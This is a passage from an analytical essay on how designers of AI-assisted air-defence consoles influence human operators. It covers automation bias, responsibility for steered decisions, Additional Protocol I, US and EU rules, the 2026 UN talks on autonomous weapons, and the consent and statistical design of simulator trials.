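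Hidden restraint can also mislead commanders. If a crew rarely attacks the wrong object, its commander may conclude that the crew has good judgment and give it a harder task on an ordinary console, without the hidden help.

### Who is responsible for a steered decision?

Suppose a hidden default and a selective display lead an operator to approve an attack on an airliner. The log contains the operator's name but probably not the designer's. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a complex automated system, she wrote in 2019, a person may become the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions".

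The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column reprinted from the *Financial Times*, quotes Elish and questions whether it is always fair to blame the last person to decide. That person may have been expected to work faster than any human can, with a machine that people tend to trust. The column adds that blaming them may leave the underlying fault in place. Both concerns are greater if someone designed the screen to produce the decision the operator is blamed for.

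Schwarz uses conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to explain what responsibility requires. People must see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the likely outcomes of a decision, and reach it in a way that is their own, without duress or undue influence. The hidden default and the selective display keep relevant information from the operator, and the reassuring voice may be an undue influence.

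Schwarz concludes that armed forces can't guarantee these conditions for AI-enabled weapons, even with a person involved in each attack. Her argument may be too broad, since soldiers have always made hurried decisions with incomplete information from other people, and we still hold some of them responsible. The argument explains why influence can reduce responsibility, but not how much influence is undue.

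Shany and Shereshevsky set a much lower standard for human choice. They value the formal ability to choose, however much pressure a person is under. They note that soldiers can be criminally responsible for what they do under intense social pressure, and that an operator with automation bias can still override the machine. They therefore see an important difference between fully autonomous weapons and systems that only make recommendations.

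That standard does not settle who should take the blame, a question they mostly leave aside. It also applies poorly to hidden steering. They assume that operators defer to a machine because they believe it judges targets better. Deferring for that reason can be a real choice, which the operator could defend afterwards. An operator who responds to a concealed influence hasn't chosen to defer to anyone. Operators would also still be formally able to refuse if a screen's design led 999 out of 1,000 of them to approve the same mistaken attack, but that ability would give the passengers very little protection.

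It seems better to treat the operator's responsibility as a matter of degree. An operator who had 20 seconds, saw the airliner's transponder code and approved the attack to finish the shift early is fully responsible, even if the display had other flaws. An operator whom the display misled about the airliner has a much better excuse. In either case, the people who designed or ordered the display are responsible for their own part, and their guilt doesn't automatically reduce the operator's.

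Investigators could estimate how much the screen contributed by replaying the case with similar operators. If 18 of 20 approved the attack on the original screen but only 4 of 20 did so on an ordinary one, the design would explain the approval much better than carelessness would. The estimate would be imperfect because people who know they are in an investigation will be more suspicious. A mistake can also be blameworthy even when it is common. Investigators could run the replay only if the armed force had recorded exactly what the operator saw.

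### Five limits and their hard cases

The arguments so far suggest five limits on influencing operators. Designers should disclose the influence, leave operators a real power to refuse, give them no false information and pursue an aim that operators would endorse. Operators' superiors should not penalise justified refusals.

If the enemy could exploit knowledge of how a screen is meant to influence operators, the force should restrict that information to its crews rather than hide it from them. A force that makes refusal the default near civil air routes, for example, would not want its opponent to know, but crews already keep more dangerous secrets. A brief mention deep in a long manual would not be enough. Operators should be able to explain how the screen is meant to influence them, which an instructor can check with a few questions.

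If manipulation has to be hidden, as Susser and colleagues hold, then an influence that operators fully understand is not manipulation. Sunstein, however, says that transparency does not justify manipulation. His view is stronger when an influence works just as well on people who know about it. According to the Straits Times column, many people trust machines even after being warned not to, so telling operators that a voice is meant to reassure them might not stop it from reassuring them. Disclosure is necessary, but the other limits still have to apply.

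An operator has a real power to refuse only if there is enough time to use it, the refusal takes effect before the launch, and the operator has an "acceptable alternative". That last term comes from the philosopher Allen Wood, whom Susser and colleagues follow on coercion. An operator who faces a court martial for every refusal has no acceptable alternative. These conditions are hardest to meet in a mass attack, because no crew can assess a new missile every two seconds. If the weapon only intercepts missiles, the force could hold the commander who set its limits responsible for each interception, and leave the operator the power to shut the whole system down.

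False information is harder to rule out when it would improve decisions. Suppose operators trust the machine too much, and a designer finds that they make fewer mistakes if the screen shows 77% confidence when the true figure is 87%. The benefit will last only until the operators find out. Some will then add ten points to every number, and others will stop believing even the accurate ones. Stating the true error rate plainly might have some of the same effect without a lie.

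Planted test targets are also false information, but there is a good case for allowing them. Operators can agree to the practice in advance without knowing when a test will come, and learn the result soon afterwards. The force must make sure that a test can't cause the weapon to fire. It should also stop testing during an attack, when a crew might mistake a real missile for an exercise.

Requiring an aim that operators would endorse rules out a design that rushes them through the queue to improve a manufacturer's sales figures. But operators can endorse terrible aims, and a crew that lost three friends that morning might welcome a display that made civilians less visible. Wood's standard is what people would endorse if their thinking were "lucid and free of error". This is better than asking an angry crew, but somebody still has to decide what lucid people would endorse. An armed force could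 consult operators from several units in peacetime and publish the aim to every crew, though the operators' agreement could never authorise an unlawful aim.

The ban on penalties is easiest to defend when an operator refuses because the evidence is doubtful, even if the object turns out to be a missile that kills 12 soldiers. The ban should also protect an operator who reasonably believes that an attack would be unlawful.

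Mercy towards a lawful target is a much harder case. Shany and Shereshevsky value the freedom to hold fire even for unexplained reasons, but no commander will promise to excuse a whim that leaves comrades to die. When the target poses no immediate danger, as with Orwell's half-dressed soldier, a force can tolerate a refusal because the law did not require the attack. The force should tell operators beforehand where that tolerance ends. If every act of mercy ends an operator's career, few operators will refuse out of mercy, even though the system still lets them.

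## Legal limits, trials and approval

An influence that operators understand and can resist may still be unlawful or ineffective. International law has many rules on what an air-defence crew may attack, but very few on how a designer may influence the crew. Anyone who wants to change the crew's screen must therefore work out what more general rules imply, and then run a trial to see whether the change helps.

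### Precautions in attack

The most important treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, although the US accepts that some of its rules bind every state as custom. Under Article 57, those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

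The operator who approves an engagement decides on an attack, and the commander who chose the countdown helped plan it. If the commander knows the countdown is too short for operators to check a label, and could safely lengthen it, it would be hard to argue that the force has done everything feasible to verify its targets, even if an operator approves every engagement.

Airliner passengers have slightly weaker protection than people on the ground. The detailed duties in Article 57 mainly protect civilians on land. For operations in the air, the article requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths, which lawyers usually read as slightly less demanding than "all feasible precautions". Deliberately attacking a civilian airliner is still unlawful.

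Trial evidence could affect what these duties require. If a force learns that a forced check near civil air routes prevents wrong engagements and lets almost no threats through, a commander will find it harder to defend leaving the check off. If the check lets through two threats for every mistake it prevents, the commander has a military reason to reject it. The article does not mention automation bias, so whether it obliges a force to counter the bias is a matter of interpretation.

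Article 57 protects civilians rather than operators, so it does not prohibit deceiving operators unless the deception makes attacks less careful. The argument for telling operators how a screen influences them must therefore be based on the ethical limits already described and on the rules for research.

### Reviewing the weapon and its screen

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty begins at the study and development stage, before purchase.

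Legal review of a weapon often depends on assumptions about its operator. If reviewers clear an air-defence system because its crew catches half of the machine's mistakes, and a redesigned screen later reduces that share to a fifth, the system in use is in effect no longer the one they cleared. Few lawyers would want to review every change of colour on a screen, but a sensible rule would be to repeat the review when a change affects what happens if the operator does nothing, how long the operator has to act, or what evidence the operator can see.

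Reviewers also need to know how the crew performs with the screen. A manufacturer's accuracy figures measure only the software, and software that is right 95% of the time may be safe with one crew but dangerous with another.

### American policy

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 text, which the Pentagon had not publicly replaced by early October 2026, does not require a person to approve every target. A commander can also exercise judgement by limiting where and when a weapon operates. American officials have argued that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

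The directive is more specific about the screen. Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires realistic testing and adequate training. None of these requirements sets a standard for how many of the machine's mistakes operators catch, so a designer could meet them all without knowing the number.

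Changing a default could affect which of the directive's rules apply. If a designer makes the air-defence system fire when the countdown expires, the system goes from being a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one. Most autonomous weapons need an additional review by senior officials, although the directive exempts some systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. Designers should therefore ask a lawyer before changing the default, even if they think of it as a minor setting.

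The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, published in August 2022, addressed bias more directly. It attributed the misidentification of targets partly to cognitive bias, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. One remedy was to have people challenge the assumptions behind a target. In early 2025, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the offices responsible for this work. The plan's practical status has been uncertain since then, so designers cannot assume that anyone still has the job of applying it to a new screen.

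### The European ban and its military exception

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some of the influences that worry critics of hidden nudges. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others.

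If this ban covered weapons, it might prohibit an AI voice that used hidden reassurance to get operators to shoot down an airliner. It would probably not prohibit a hidden technique that only made them more careful, because the ban requires significant harm. The Act is therefore more permissive than Susser and colleagues' account, which counts hidden influence that exploits a weakness as manipulation even when its results are good.

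The Act also mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on the output. Awareness may not prevent over-reliance, since the students whom Skitka taught about automation errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

None of this applies to AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same decision software to airports and armies must comply for the airport version, but an air-defence console is outside the Act. A European defence ministry could still write similar requirements into its contracts. At a meeting listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made the general point that procurement is when buyers specify how people and machines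 will interact.

### Automation bias in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties, which decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group worked on the "elements" of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

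Under a short provision in the group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". They should also provide understandable interfaces, train operators in the capabilities and limits of a weapon's autonomous functions, and include realistic simulations in testing. The group's 2023 report had already called for operator training, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

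The draft did not explain how to reduce automation bias or how a state would show that it had done so, so a force could claim to have taken a measure by putting up a poster about over-reliance. It also did not mention the opposite error, trusting the machine too little, so a state could follow the draft by making operators distrust everything the machine proposes. Its advice on bias, training and interfaces used the word "should", and its opening lines stated that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

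Campaigners wanted to turn such advice into duties. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition, welcomed the paragraph on interfaces and training because it would help users understand how a weapon works. Its statement *Box IV* (2026), on the part of the draft that covers automation bias, called for that text to become part of a binding agreement. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, had replied that existing law was enough.

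By the summer, the draft had become more demanding in some respects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, urged states to keep the draft's provisions on testing in realistic and variable conditions. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also defended requirements that a weapon's functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, arguing that human control is meaningful only if people can rely on such properties.

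The text then changed in the last days of the talks. In a machine-made transcript on the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained one amendment by saying that understanding is difficult to ensure. States would instead ensure that the system "can be understood", which is a weaker standard. A system with a 300-page manual may be understandable in principle even if an operator with four seconds left to act does not know why it has labelled an airliner as a missile.

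The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But after states including Russia and the US insisted on changes, the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict.

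Those deletions matter for regulating influence on operators because designers make many of the important choices before the weapon is in use, and because the objection to manipulating operators is mainly ethical. Human Rights Watch does not list the provisions on automation bias or operator training among the deletions, which suggests, but does not prove, that they survived in some form.

*Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), written for the Dutch research institute HCSS, found that the companies that build the screens also have few direct obligations under the new framework. It calls for stronger technical standards and continuous legal review of materially modified systems. That would help with a screen that changes with every software update, provided that "materially modified" covers changes in the operators' behavior as well as the weapon's.

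The group's definition could mean that more of these changes need review. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Read literally, the new wording might cover an item because it can contribute to an attack, and the item might then need a review under Article 36. This could include separate software that ranks targets for the operator. Sari says it is unclear whether states intended this, and the chair maintained that the new phrase means much the same as the old one.

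### What the November conference decided

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November 2026. It did not adopt a treaty or agree to negotiate one, but it gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

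Around 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that human control is important but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves, according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

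The decision creates no new duty for designers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing law still applies to autonomous weapons. But for at least the next two years, how much anyone must do about automation bias will depend mostly on national policy, so a force that wants a serious standard will have to set one itself.

### Stating the error and telling the crew

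A force that wants to add a forced check to its air-defence screen should first write down the error and the aim in a form that a trial could prove wrong. For example, it could write that crews catch 40% of the machine's mistakes and that the check should raise this to 60%. "Improve vigilance" is useless as an aim because almost any result would count as success. The force should also state why it wants to change the screen rather than fix the software. If most of the mistakes involve scheduled airliners, a better link to flight data might prevent them without adding to the operator's work.

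The designers should then explain the check to the crew, including when it appears and what it is meant to change. This could complicate the trial, because hearing about the machine's mistakes may make operators look more closely even if the check doesn't work. The designers can address this by giving everyone the same briefing but only half of them the check, so that any difference between the groups is more likely to come from the check itself.

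The force's contract should require the manufacturer to disclose every default, time limit and confidence threshold, and to report any change to them. Otherwise an update might alter the screen halfway through the trial without the force knowing.

### Consent under command

An armed force can order its crews to train on a new console. But once researchers randomly assign operators to different screens and study their mistakes, the operators are also research subjects, and the force should ask for their consent. A request from a superior is hard to refuse, so the Pentagon's research rules prohibit superiors from influencing subordinates' decisions to take part and from attending recruitment sessions.

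Someone outside the chain of command should therefore explain the study and collect the answers. Commanders must also be unable to tell who has refused. One way to do this is to send the whole crew to the simulator at the same times. Those who decline use the ordinary screen, as half of the participants do anyway, and the researchers keep no data on them.

Before operators agree to take part in a trial, researchers should tell them that some proposals will be deliberate mistakes, though not which ones, and who will see their results. A commander who receives the scores of a four-person crew can probably guess who approved the proposal to attack an airliner, so the researchers should report results only for larger groups.

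A trial may reveal that one operator approves everything, and that person may soon be on duty with real aircraft overhead. Reporting them would break a promise of confidentiality, but saying nothing could endanger passengers. The researchers should decide how to handle such a result before they recruit anyone, and describe the arrangement in the consent form. They could, for example, offer extra training to every participant who falls below a stated level.

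### How many mistakes a trial needs

A small trial can easily miss a useful effect or report one that isn't there. The usual convention is to accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and to want an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting the difference that matters. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of mistakes that the two groups catch and *p̄* is their average, the number of mistakes each group must face is:

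*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 40% to 60%:

*n* = [1.96 × 0.707 + 0.84 × 0.693]² / 0.2² ≈ 97

That is close to the earlier estimate of 95, and at a 5% error rate it means about 1,940 proposals per group. At a quiet base, that many might take years to accumulate. Nobody would know for certain which live proposals had been wrong, especially when the crew had fired. The researchers must therefore plant the mistakes in a simulator.

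This calculation assumes that every decision is independent, which would be roughly true if 97 operators in each group each faced one mistake. In practice each operator will face several, and a careful operator will tend to catch most of them while a careless one misses most. Ten decisions by one person therefore tell the researchers less than ten decisions by ten people. If each operator faces *m* mistakes and the correlation between their decisions is *ρ*, the researchers should multiply the total by:

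1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With ten mistakes each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 184 mistakes instead of 97. The table shows other designs with the same correlation.

| Mistakes per operator | Mistakes needed per group | Operators needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 |
| 5 | 136 | 28 |
| 10 | 184 | 19 |
| 20 | 281 | 15 |
| 50 | 572 | 12 |

Longer sessions soon stop reducing the number of operators needed. Even if each operator faced thousands of mistakes, the trial would need about ten per group, so a single crew can't run this kind of trial on itself. The correlation of 0.1 is also an assumption. If it were 0.3, a trial with ten mistakes per operator would need 36 operators per group rather than 19. A small pilot could give a rough estimate of the true correlation.

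The trial would need fewer operators if each one used both screens, because each person could serve as their own comparison. But someone who has spent a morning with a forced check may keep looking at the transponder code after the check is removed. Although that habit would be good for the operator, it would hide part of the check's effect.

### Limits on both kinds of error

Before the trial begins, the force should also set a limit on how many additional real threats it is willing to let through. If it waits for the results, people who like the new screen will find reasons to accept any figure. The commander should choose the limit with legal and technical advice, and the manufacturer should have no vote.

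Suppose crews refuse 2% of valid proposals on the ordinary screen, and the commander will reject the check unless the trial rules out a rise of two percentage points or more in that rate. A two-point rise would let through 19 more threats in every 1,000 proposals, as in the earlier invented example. If the check has no effect on how often crews refuse valid proposals, the researchers need about 770 valid proposals per group for an 80% chance of ruling out such a rise, using a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

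The share of proposals that contain planted mistakes determines how many valid ones each group sees. Each group has 19 operators, and each operator sees ten mistakes. If the researchers made half the proposals wrong, the trial would finish quickly, but each group would see only 190 valid proposals, far too few to measure the second kind of error. If a more realistic 5% are wrong, each operator sees 200 proposals and the group sees 3,610 valid ones. About 2,200 would be enough, even if repeated decisions by one person are slightly correlated (0.01).

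The realistic rate also avoids teaching operators to expect a mistake every few seconds. At one proposal every ten seconds, 200 proposals take only about 33 minutes, and the researchers can divide them between several sessions. A stricter limit would require many more proposals. Ruling out a rise of one point would take about 8,900 valid proposals per group on the same assumptions.

The researchers should also set the date for analysing the results in advance. If they check five times during the trial and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. If the force wants the option of stopping early, the researchers can use a stricter significance threshold for each check.

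### A trial under realistic stress

A trial of the check, like a test of training, should put operators under pressure. It should use the real console and the real time limits, and include tired crews and long, dull periods as well as heavy attacks. The researchers should count expired proposals separately, because the check may slow operators down.

People who did not design the screen should write the test scenarios. A designer who has built a check for misidentified airliners will naturally think of that case when writing the test. Independent writers are more likely to include a medical flight on an unusual route, or an enemy drone that imitates civil traffic. UNIDIR has prepared a set of scenarios on autonomous weapons and the laws of war, according to UNODA's list of events. A force could adapt these but would need to add the radar tracks and countdowns that an operator would face.

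A trial can't fully reproduce the stress of a real attack, because nobody in a simulator believes that a missile is about to kill them, and researchers can't ethically make them believe it. Trial results will therefore probably be better than performance in a real attack. A force can allow for this by introducing the check on only a few consoles at first.

### Logging, review and withdrawal

If the check passes both limits, the force still needs to know what happens after people get used to it. The log should record what the operator could see, the versions of the software and the screen, the machine's proposal, the operator's decision and the time it took. It should also distinguish a refusal from an expired countdown. If investigators later establish what the object was, they should add that to the log. According to Anews, public information often does not show how far people were involved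 in a particular attack, and such records would help with this wider problem.

The force cannot tell from logs alone whether operators still catch the machine's mistakes, so it should keep planting a few mistakes in training. It should plant them on live consoles only under the safeguards described earlier. Suppose 12 operators each face three planted mistakes a month and catch about 60% of them. With the same correlation of 0.1, the margin of error on that rate is about 18 percentage points for one month and 12 for three. A bad month could easily be due to chance, so the force should judge the results every quarter, or sooner if something goes badly wrong.

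A software update should trigger an earlier review, since a more accurate machine can make a useful check harmful.

When the force approves the check, it should set an end date, so that someone has to produce new evidence to keep the check. Shortly before that date, the force can compare the check with the ordinary screen in the simulator again. If operators catch no more mistakes with the check than without it, the force should remove it. They may have learned to look at the transponder code by themselves, or they may have learned to click through the check without looking. The share of planted mistakes they catch on the ordinary screen will help show which. If they have learned to look by themselves, the force should test them again a few months after removing the check, in case they stop.
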